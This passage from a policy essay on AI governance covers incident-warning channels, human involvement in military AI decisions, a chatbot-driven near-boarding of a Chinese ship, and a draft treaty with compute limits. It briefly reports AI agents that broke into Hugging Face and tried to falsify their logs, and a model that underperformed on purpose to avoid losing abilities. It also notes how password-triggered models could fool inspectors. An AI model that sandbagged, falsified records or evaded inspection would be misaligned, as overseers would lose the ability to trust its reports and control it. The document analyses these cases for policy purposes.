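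Two features of the convention would transfer well to AI. First, the duty to warn begins when a release across a border is possible, even if no harm has occurred. For AI, this would require a warning once a developer learned that an agent had escaped onto the open internet and could reach the other country's systems. The hospital case would then qualify before the agent reached the hospital. The Hugging Face case would also qualify, because agents able to break into one company over the internet might have been able to break into a foreign one. Second, the convention applies the duty to facilities under a country's jurisdiction, much as Bessent applies it to a country's own models.

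The drafters did not define "radiological safety significance" or specify a dose or quantity of radiation, so the country with the accident decides whether its neighbours need to know. When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima power station in March 2011, Japan contacted the IAEA the same day, since the accident was clearly significant. The rule works less well for smaller or more embarrassing releases. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material, but no government reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in the journal PNAS in 2019 that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denied. The amounts that reached most of Europe were too small to endanger health, so even a government that admitted the release could have argued that the convention did not require it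 to tell anyone.

The term "serious incident" would give an AI company or its government the same room to avoid issuing a warning. In the Australian case, OpenAI could have argued, perhaps sincerely, that an intrusion that didn't involve patient records was not serious. A numerical threshold would prevent this, but there is no unit for AI incidents comparable to a dose of radiation. The practical alternative is to list events that always count, such as any unauthorised entry by an agent into a hospital, a power grid or a government network in the other country, and to end the list with "other serious incidents" to cover anything the drafters failed to foresee.

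Nuclear regulators also have a graded scale like the one Liu seems to want. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, runs from 0 to 7. Japanese regulators first rated Fukushima at 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the earthquake. Nobody could measure the full release while the reactors were still out of control, so the regulators were not necessarily being evasive. The IAEA intends the scale for explaining events to the public, and the duty to notify doesn't depend on it. An AI channel could work the same way, with an immediate warning for anything on the list and a grade once investigators know what happened.

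Breaches of the convention are easier to detect than breaches of an AI agreement would be. Radioactive material drifts across borders, so a government that doesn't report a large release can expect other countries to detect it, as Sweden did in 1986. An escaped AI agent may leave no evidence except log entries, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs.

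## What human involvement in military decisions means

According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that people must be involved in military decisions. Unlike an incident channel, which helps only after something has gone wrong, this rule is meant to prevent a machine from starting a war that nobody decided to fight. Few would object to it, partly because "involved" could mean anything from choosing every target to switching on a machine and leaving it unsupervised.

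### What Bessent said and what China confirmed

Only American officials have described the agreement. On 20 November, the day after the leaders met, Bessent told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that the leaders had ruled out letting SI act autonomously in "major" military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a third version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision SI makes, while the third covers only the start of a major operation. Presumably no government has ever started one without a human being involved, so the third version would require no change.

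Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The White House did not respond to The Epoch Times' request for further comment before publication (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

China has not publicly confirmed it. The nearest Chinese wording is Xi's call for AI to remain "under human control", in the Xinhua readout that Rediff quotes. That sentence doesn't mention weapons or military decisions, and it reports what Xi proposed, not what the two men agreed. "Control" is also stronger than "involved", because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

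China does not appear to have denied Bessent's account, which fits earlier Chinese complaints. During the American war with Iran in the spring of 2026, China warned the United States against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", according to The EurAsian Times. The leaders may well have agreed on something like the rule Bessent described, but the wording comes only from him.

### Involved, decision, major and SI

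Military writers say that a person is "in the loop" when a machine cannot attack until that person approves, and "on the loop" when the machine attacks by itself but the person watches and can stop it. In a weaker sense, a person is involved if they only switched the machine on. Amir Husain, who co-wrote a book on AI in war, told Fortune (2026) that some autonomous drones have to operate without human guidance when an enemy jams their signals. Whoever launched such a drone can then no longer approve its target or call it back. Bessent's first version forbids these drones if involvement requires the power to stop an attack, but allows them if launching them counts as involvement.

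The American government probably understands human involvement loosely. Frudd reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. With those plans, the government is unlikely to have promised seven weeks later that a person would approve every shot.

The phrase "decisions that SI makes" causes a different difficulty, because in many military uses the machine officially decides nothing, even if an officer accepts its every suggestion. Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare*, an extract from a Bloomberg article, reports that a spokesperson for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the AI tools in the Iran war didn't make targeting decisions or replace people. By that account, there were no targeting decisions by SI for anyone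 to be involved in, and Bessent's first version would have had no effect on targeting in the war.

Bessent did not explain whether "major" refers to the number of troops, the number of deaths, or the risk of a wider war. Defending one ship against one missile is probably minor and an invasion is certainly major, but a raid by thirty commandos on a nuclear laboratory could have worse consequences than an artillery battle between thousands of soldiers. Negotiators could avoid the word by listing the actions they have in mind, such as using nuclear weapons, attacking the other country's territory, or disabling satellites that warn of missile launches.

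The interim definition of SI in Trump's order is broad. It probably includes the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, because the gun predicts the path of an incoming missile and decides whether to shoot at it. This breadth is useful because a crude program can start a war as easily as a sophisticated one. But it also makes the phrase "any military decisions" far too broad, since the phrase would cover software that calculates how many spare tyres to send to a base.

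### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi had already reached a narrower agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting.

The 2024 wording has other advantages over Bessent's. It requires human control, not just involvement, and it names one kind of weapon instead of referring to "major" actions. It also works without a definition of AI, since it rules out giving the decision to any machine, whether or not that machine counts as AI.

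The statement with China refers only to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who orders a nuclear strike because a computer has wrongly reported an attack still controls that decision. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising to keep human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that promise to the software that warns of an attack.

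The omission matters because false warnings have happened. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Because a person questioned the information first, nobody had to decide whether to launch Soviet missiles.

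### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, applies only to American forces. Since 2012 it has required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* reports that critics find the 2023 version too vague and object that a senior official can grant a waiver. The waiver removes a review by senior officials when the military need is urgent, but the requirement of human judgement still applies. The waiver is still a weakness, because a weapon could fail that requirement without any senior official having checked.

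The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. American diplomats told the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. A gun that shoots down missiles, for example, needs less supervision than a drone that targets people. But the department that wants a weapon also decides how much human judgement is appropriate for it. Requiring "judgment" also allows more automation than requiring "control", because a commander can exercise judgement in advance by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on.

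Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that studies nuclear weapons, said in the same article that the directive does not apply specifically to nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement covers only nuclear weapons, so the two formulas barely overlap.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes a weapon as autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it can select and attack targets without human intervention. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

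This definition avoids the argument about the word "superintelligence". A News points out that some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and even an old-fashioned landmine arguably selects its target, using a spring mechanism. Any new name Trump gives AI would not change which weapons the diplomats in Geneva are discussing.

The Geneva drafts of 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the one that many other governments prefer. "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as "appropriate". But the drafts also proposed limits on a weapon's targets, how long it may operate and how large an area it may cover. An investigator could check those limits more easily than the quality of someone's judgement.

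At the talks in 2018, China proposed banning a much narrower set of weapons. The features it listed included no human intervention during the entire task and no way to stop the weapon once it had started. Almost any weapon with an off switch would escape such a ban. If Chinese officials apply the same thinking to Bessent's sentence, they will have to do very little to satisfy the word "involved".

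Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. The conference ended early on 21 November, less than two days after Trump and Xi met. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nonetheless called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called it a missed opportunity.

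Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations refused to accept "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". According to RTS, most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the conference's midpoint. The convention's members decide by consensus, so the majority could not outvote the others.

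The American government opposed binding limits in Geneva in the same week that it announced an understanding with Xi. These positions are consistent if the understanding is not binding. They suggest that the administration is willing to make promises about human involvement as long as it can interpret them itself.

### An officer with a list of targets

The table applies the four formulas to three cases: an officer approving a machine's target list within seconds, a ship's automatic missile defence, and the American operation in 2026 that nearly ended with troops boarding a Chinese ship.

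| Formula | Target list | Missile defence | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent's account, 2026 | Satisfied | Satisfied if switching it on is enough | Satisfied |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Unclear; the software may not be part of a weapon | Allowed with a human supervisor | Does not apply |
| Geneva drafts, 2025 | Probably does not apply, because a person approves the targets | Probably allowed, with limits | Does not apply |

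In 2024, intelligence officers described a real target list of this kind to the Israeli magazine +972. They said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a militant by a program called Lavender before authorising an air strike. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to check targets independently. If the officers' account is right, every strike satisfied Bessent's formula, because a human was in the loop.

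In twenty seconds, an operator can notice that a target is a hospital if it is labeled on the screen, but can't find out whether the program has confused two people with the same name. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a targeting program trained for one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another, and that operators cannot reliably catch such errors in time. It argues that supervision fails under realistic conditions because people have too little time and tend to trust a machine's answer over their own doubts, a habit known as automation bias.

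More senior people would not necessarily do better. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reports that one expert compared having an AI adviser at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Officials might hesitate to contradict it, especially when short of time, so keeping a human in the loop might not prevent the AI from "effectively running the show".

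A useful rule would require that the person approving a target has enough time, can see the evidence and is free to refuse. An army could test this during exercises by putting false targets into the lists that officers receive and counting how many they reject. If the officers approved nearly all the false targets, their involvement would be a formality.

### A gun that cannot wait

A strict rule that a human must approve each shot would do harm in missile defence. A missile that flies just above the waves may give a ship's crew only seconds to react, so a gun that had to wait for approval might fire too late. A sailor can still supervise the gun and switch it off if, for example, a friendly aircraft approaches.

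Directive 3000.09 allows some supervised defences of crewed ships and bases without its senior review, as long as they shoot at objects and not people. The ICRC's proposal would probably allow them too, because it would prohibit only weapons that directly target people or are unpredictable, and restrict the rest. Under Bessent's account, these defences are legal only if switching them on or supervising them counts as involvement. The word "major" in his account might exempt them from the ban on autonomous action, but his first version covers "any" decision.

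Human approval doesn't guarantee a good result either. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers operating the battery launched an interceptor, which killed both of the jet's crew. The soldiers were in the loop, but the only evidence they had time to consider came from the system that had misclassified the jet.

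### The Chinese ship

The near-boarding is the most important of the three cases because it involved American forces, a Chinese ship and a chatbot. Truthout's *Trump Attempts to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as a near "attack". Lillis and Cohen's original CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), describes plans to intercept the ship, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) specifies that the plan was to board it.

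Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts CNN's findings. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

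Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war".

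The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans. It said it was committed to the "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" but did not deny the story.

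People asked the question and circulated the answer, and commanders ordered the operation. Bessent's rule would have been satisfied even if the troops had boarded the ship, because a human had decided to send them. The boarding probably would not have counted as a "major military operation" either, though it could have led to one.

The human check worked in the end, but only just, and people could have made it much earlier. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because the commanders had no reason to suspect from the standard format that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion. A rule for such cases would have to apply to information instead of decisions. It might require a report to identify any conclusion that came from AI, and a second analyst to check that conclusion against the original evidence before anyone acted on it.

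American forces apparently have no such common rule. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that different parts of the government use different AI systems, with no single standard for checking their output. It quotes a source as saying there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. Comparable errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources, cited by The Maritime Executive.

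The Chinese complaint in the spring about AI "excessively" affecting war decisions fits this case better than Bessent's sentence does. "Excessively" is vague, but "affecting" includes a machine that gives bad advice to the person who makes the decision.

### Whether a vague promise is better than none

Supporters of a vague agreement can argue that the two governments could reach it quickly, while they might never agree on a precise one. A vague agreement also gives an officer in either country something to cite against a colleague who suggests automating a missile launch, and it would make an open breach embarrassing. Vague statements have come before serious treaties. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, in a sentence that included no definitions and provided for no inspectors. Two years later they signed a treaty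 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, although nobody can prove that the sentence helped. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the 1985 sentence in Shenzhen.

But Reagan and Gorbachev published their sentence in a joint statement. An American officer who wanted to cite the Shenzhen understanding would have only a television interview, and a Chinese officer would find nothing about military decisions in Xinhua's account. An unclear promise may also make people less careful because they think someone has dealt with the problem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain human, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army wants AI to decide faster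 than its opponents, which gives its officers a reason to interpret "involved" as loosely as the Americans do.

The reply seems stronger than the argument while the promise remains unwritten. The two governments could publish an agreed sentence in English and Chinese with little more effort than the conversation took. The United States could also settle part of the matter alone. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, but neither has passed.

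That sentence does not need to mention AI or SI. It could say that before either country's forces attack the other's territory, satellites or ships, or board its ships, a person with the power to refuse must check the evidence, including any from a machine. This would cover the Chinese ship and still let a navy shoot down missiles automatically. It would not protect people in a third country whose names appeared on a target list, which would probably make it easier for the two governments to sign.

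## Draft treaties that limit superintelligence by measurable thresholds

Trump and Xi could agree in conversation that people should be involved in military decisions, without taking any further steps. An agreement to limit the development of superintelligence would need a limit that inspectors could check, preferably before the dangerous machine exists, because each government would suspect the other of continuing development in secret.

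*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to write such a limit, and no bill or summit text specifies as fully what an inspector would measure. Scher and colleagues belong to MIRI, whose governance team welcomed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Their draft treaty would begin with the United States and China and admit other countries later. Neither government has proposed it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't yet exist.

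### A definition that inspectors would not have to apply

The paper defines artificial superintelligence twice. Its introduction describes it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which is stricter than Bostrom's definition because "all" allows no exceptions. The treaty text instead defines it as an AI whose superhuman abilities mean that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition fits the treaty's purpose better, but nobody can test for it, because the only conclusive evidence would be the destruction of humanity.

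The draft solves this with a presumption that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Some countries' drug laws similarly presume that anyone who carries more than a certain amount of a drug intends to sell it, so prosecutors only have to show how much the person carried. Inspectors under the treaty would only have to measure the training, without deciding what counts as superintelligence.

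The presumption is harsh on innocent projects because the treaty would treat a laboratory that trained a large weather model without permission as seeking a machine able to destroy humanity. The treaty's technical body could authorise safe projects in advance, including ones above the limit, and the draft names medical technology and self-driving vehicles as candidates. Advance authorisation matters because the draft also allows members to respond to violations with sabotage or air strikes, though only as a last resort and only if necessary and proportionate.

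The draft also defines AI broadly. The drafters admit that the definition may be too broad, and that it should not cover spelling checkers. The breadth does little harm, because a spelling checker falls far below the training limits.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They therefore use training computation as a proxy, which an engineer can estimate with a simple formula:

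C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training computation, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

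A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta released a model of about this size, Llama 3 70B, in 2024. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to train another, because its limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer using the same amount of text could stay within the limit only with a model below about 11 billion parameters. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would not face the extra duties that follow from that presumption.

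The table compares these limits with those in the two American bills. It also shows how long a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips working at half their top speed in a low-precision format. Together, the 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training computation | Time on 16 H100s | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | Draft treaty: inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
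| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | Draft treaty: bans further training of a finished model |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | Draft treaty: bans any training run |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | EU AI Act: presumes systemic risk; Sanders-Casar bill: pauses development |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 years | Hawley-Blumenthal bill: requires developers to join a testing programme |

The draft bans training at a tenth of the level at which the EU only adds duties. The drafters chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they had trained about 30 above 10²⁵, beginning with GPT-4.

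People could keep using those models, but developers could not improve them much, because the draft would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of what the smallest of those 30 models took to train. Chips can do more operations per second if each is less precise, but the draft counts every low-precision operation in full, so switching to lower precision would not reduce a developer's counted total.

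### Finding the chips

Inspectors can find chips more easily than software. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. An undeclared cluster at that limit could perform enough computation to require approval in about a week, but would need two years to reach the amount that is banned. Few individuals own a cluster that powerful.

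An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and give written approval before a run above 10²² FLOP could begin at a declared facility. They would examine the training code and data and check that the developer was using only methods on an approved list. After approval, cameras and power meters would monitor the chips, and inspectors could repeat some of the declared computations to check that the results matched those declared.

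The draft would also let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. A facility with slow connections could therefore still run existing models but could not easily train new ones.

The hardest part is finding undeclared clusters. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that anything below 100 would be quite difficult. But at the speeds in the table, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. The draft therefore forbids much that governments might not detect, and relies on sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find what they miss. Missing a small cluster is less alarming than it sounds, because a model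 just over the limit would be no more capable than many that already exist. The same 1,000 chips would have to run in secret for more than three years to reach 10²⁶.

Inspection can also reveal secrets. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, considers a milder agreement in which the two countries would declare and monitor training runs above a certain size without having to limit them. It warns that even then, each additional check may reveal something valuable to the other side. A Chinese inspector who reads an American company's training code could learn how to train a better model. The drafters would keep the code and data on site, log everyone who looked at them, and use less intrusive methods at military facilities, but they still list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic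 that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

Another objection is that a country outside the treaty could build superintelligence while the members held back. MIRI answers that the treaty could work without every country, because a coalition that controls the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter the rest. This argument is fairly convincing while so few companies can make the chips, but it becomes weaker as other countries learn to make their own or developers learn to manage with fewer.

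### How a fixed limit loses its force

Developers do learn to manage with fewer. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, the time it takes for a result to become possible with less computation is

t = log(C₁ / C₂) / log g

where C₁ is the computation that the result needs now and C₂ is the smaller amount. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that g is about 3. At that rate, a result that needed 10²⁵ FLOP will need only 10²⁴ after log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would take about 1.3 years. A developer could then train the equivalent of a banned model without breaking the limit.

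The limit on chips would have to fall in the same way. If 16 H100s are the most a government can safely leave unmonitored today, then at the threefold rate the number falls to one after about two and a half years. MIRI puts the capacity of one H100 at three to ten times that of most home computers, so inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers one or two years later. The drafters doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

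Progress can also jump ahead of its average rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another invention of that size could make the limit far too loose before inspectors learned of it.

The drafters would restrict research as well as training, because they argue that limiting only computation would let progress continue through better methods. They acknowledge that this is the most controversial part of the plan and call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". The ban would not cover research on specific applications, such as diagnosing diseases. They expect it to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, and inspectors could interview them.

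Unlike the limit on computation, the research ban is vague. It covers, among other things, training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". An office of the technical body would decide which methods fit that description. Researchers could ask the office in advance instead of finding out in court, but the answer would depend on people's judgement rather than a measurement.

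The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much of this research themselves. That was reasonable in August 2025, when the drafters judged that models were not obviously capable enough. The assumption is weaker now, because METR has found that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. A treaty signed in 2027 that let all existing models keep running would have to restrict what people use them for, and the drafters expect such controls to be more invasive than limits on training.

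### Who may move the limits

The limits lose force over time, so they may need to be lowered. Under the draft, the technical body can change the limits, but the United States and China, which initially make up its Executive Council, can each veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other members may recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them.

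The drafters see the need for consensus as protection against governments that want to relax the rules. It prevents a government from raising the limit by a vote, but it also lets a government that wants looser rules veto every reduction while better methods make more possible under the same limit. At the threefold rate, a limit that stayed at 10²⁴ for four years would allow what had once taken about 8 × 10²⁵. The drafters could fix this by having the limit fall automatically each year unless both countries agreed to leave it alone, so that a veto would keep the limit falling.

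### What deterrence requires a rival to see

States may also be able to stop a rival without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it could produce a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. The sabotage could mean hacking the project or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

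For the threat to work, both sides need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, dismiss "AGI" as too empty a term for this purpose. They propose "intelligence recursion" instead, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from research in which AI assists people. A state would therefore need to recognise, early enough to act and with enough confidence to risk a war, that a rival's AI research had become fully autonomous.

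AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than the strategy acknowledges, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. The criticism is sound because, although a satellite can find a data centre, one where AI agents are designing their successors looks much like one where they are answering customers' emails. A spy inside the company might know the difference, but would also be unsure if the company's own staff disagreed about how much the agents were contributing.

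David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, objects that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months or years, and that governments could otherwise choose an earlier line. They also deny that a line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating, and nobody has tested that threat. But everyone would notice a blackout across the United States, while a fully automated laboratory might give no such sign. The comparison therefore supports being vague about how a state would respond more than about what it is looking for.

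Sabotage would probably only buy time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt progress, and warns that if companies protected their projects well against hackers, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that deterrence needs to develop into something more stable, with inspections and enforcement. Their position is therefore fairly close to the draft treaty, which also permits sabotage. The main difference is that under the treaty, both governments would agree on a numerical threshold before either attacked.

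### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do would catch small, dangerous models that a count of training operations misses. But if the test comes after training, the model already exists and somebody could steal it. Developers could test at intervals during training, which helps if the model's abilities grow gradually.

A treaty would also have to specify who tests the models, because a developer wants its model to pass and a rival government might want it to fail. The draft assigns testing to the technical body's own staff, at monitored facilities, and keeps the details secret by default. This is probably the fairest option, though rival governments would have to trust the staff with their companies' best models.

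The model might also underperform on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on an arithmetic test when it was given documents indicating that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. Testers can often recover a hidden ability by training the model briefly on correct answers, but they can't be sure they have recovered everything. A government could also cheat by training a model to fail the inspectors' questions but answer correctly when given a password.

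The drafters would use tests to learn what a given amount of computation can produce and adjust the limits accordingly, not to decide whether a model is legal. This seems the best use for tests, because a model that hid its abilities would mislead inspectors about where to set the limit but could not by itself get around it.

A single score would be simpler to negotiate than a set of tests. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that companies devote a quarter of their computation to safety once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. ptd assumes that danger doubles every five points, while admitting that this is inaccurate. On that assumption, a model at 205 would be almost 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, which the post lists at 169. Nobody can know how much more dangerous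 it would be. The index may rank models well, but it doesn't measure danger, and that error matters less when the threshold triggers a modest duty to devote more computation to safety than when it triggers a ban.

### A list of dangerous abilities

Inspectors could instead look for particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing biological weapons. The Sanders-Casar bill takes this approach with its list of precursors. Such a list covers machines that are dangerous but not superintelligent. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Mythos wasn't a superintelligence by any definition that requires superiority in nearly every field, but a limit on hacking ability would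 have covered it.

It would also have covered a tool that is useful to defenders. A treaty could restrict who may use such a model instead of forbidding it. The more serious objection is that a list can include only the dangers its drafters have thought of, and a superintelligence might be dangerous in a way nobody has foreseen. The draft treaty's own definition, the ability to destroy humanity by any means, covers unforeseen dangers but can't be tested. A list that ended with that definition would cover both foreseen and unforeseen dangers, and inspectors would in practice work from the specific items before it. Liu Chong's doubts about abstract red lines would apply mainly to the last item.

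### Machines that do the research

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer to watch for the automation of AI research. They want the government to work out in advance how much automation is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made further automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing automation this way would do more good than harm, so they want the government to prepare now and decide later whether to do it.

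This trigger is the closest to Good's intelligence explosion, and it would apply before a superintelligence existed. But automation arrives gradually, and a word such as "fully" leaves room for evasion. A company could keep one engineer to approve every experiment its agents proposed, and claim that people were still in charge. The engineer would decide little, like an officer who approves a target list in seconds.

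A treaty could instead base its threshold on results, and apply once AI had doubled the speed of progress. This would be difficult to verify. The confidence interval of METR's estimate for Anthropic extended well to either side of two, so even inspectors with extraordinary access to the company's data could not have said whether it had crossed the threshold. Washington and Beijing would presumably each choose the end of the interval that suited them. Fist and colleagues want companies to tell the government more about their automated research, and better data might narrow the interval. Until it does, this threshold is more suitable for triggering an inspection than a ban.

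### The dispute over "heavy" missiles

Arms control negotiators have struggled to agree on definitions before. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) by signing an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The agreement also barred both sides from converting launchers for light land-based missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones, but it didn't define "heavy" because the Soviet negotiators would not accept a common definition.

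The American delegation said in its own statement that it would regard a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile in service. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was considerably larger than the SS-11 it replaced. Critics in Washington accused the Soviet government of cheating, but it had not broken the agreement because it had never accepted the American definition. One government cannot define a term for both, so the American account of what Xi accepted in September 2026 has the same weakness.

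The SALT II treaty of 1979 did define a heavy missile, by its weight at launch and the weight it could carry. It drew the line at the SS-19, the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed by then. The Americans got an exact definition by accepting the weapon they had complained about. Negotiators on AI would face similar pressure to set the limit just above the leading company's best model, whereas the MIRI draft sets it below dozens of existing models. The word "significantly" in the draft's research ban could also cause the same quarrel over definitions.

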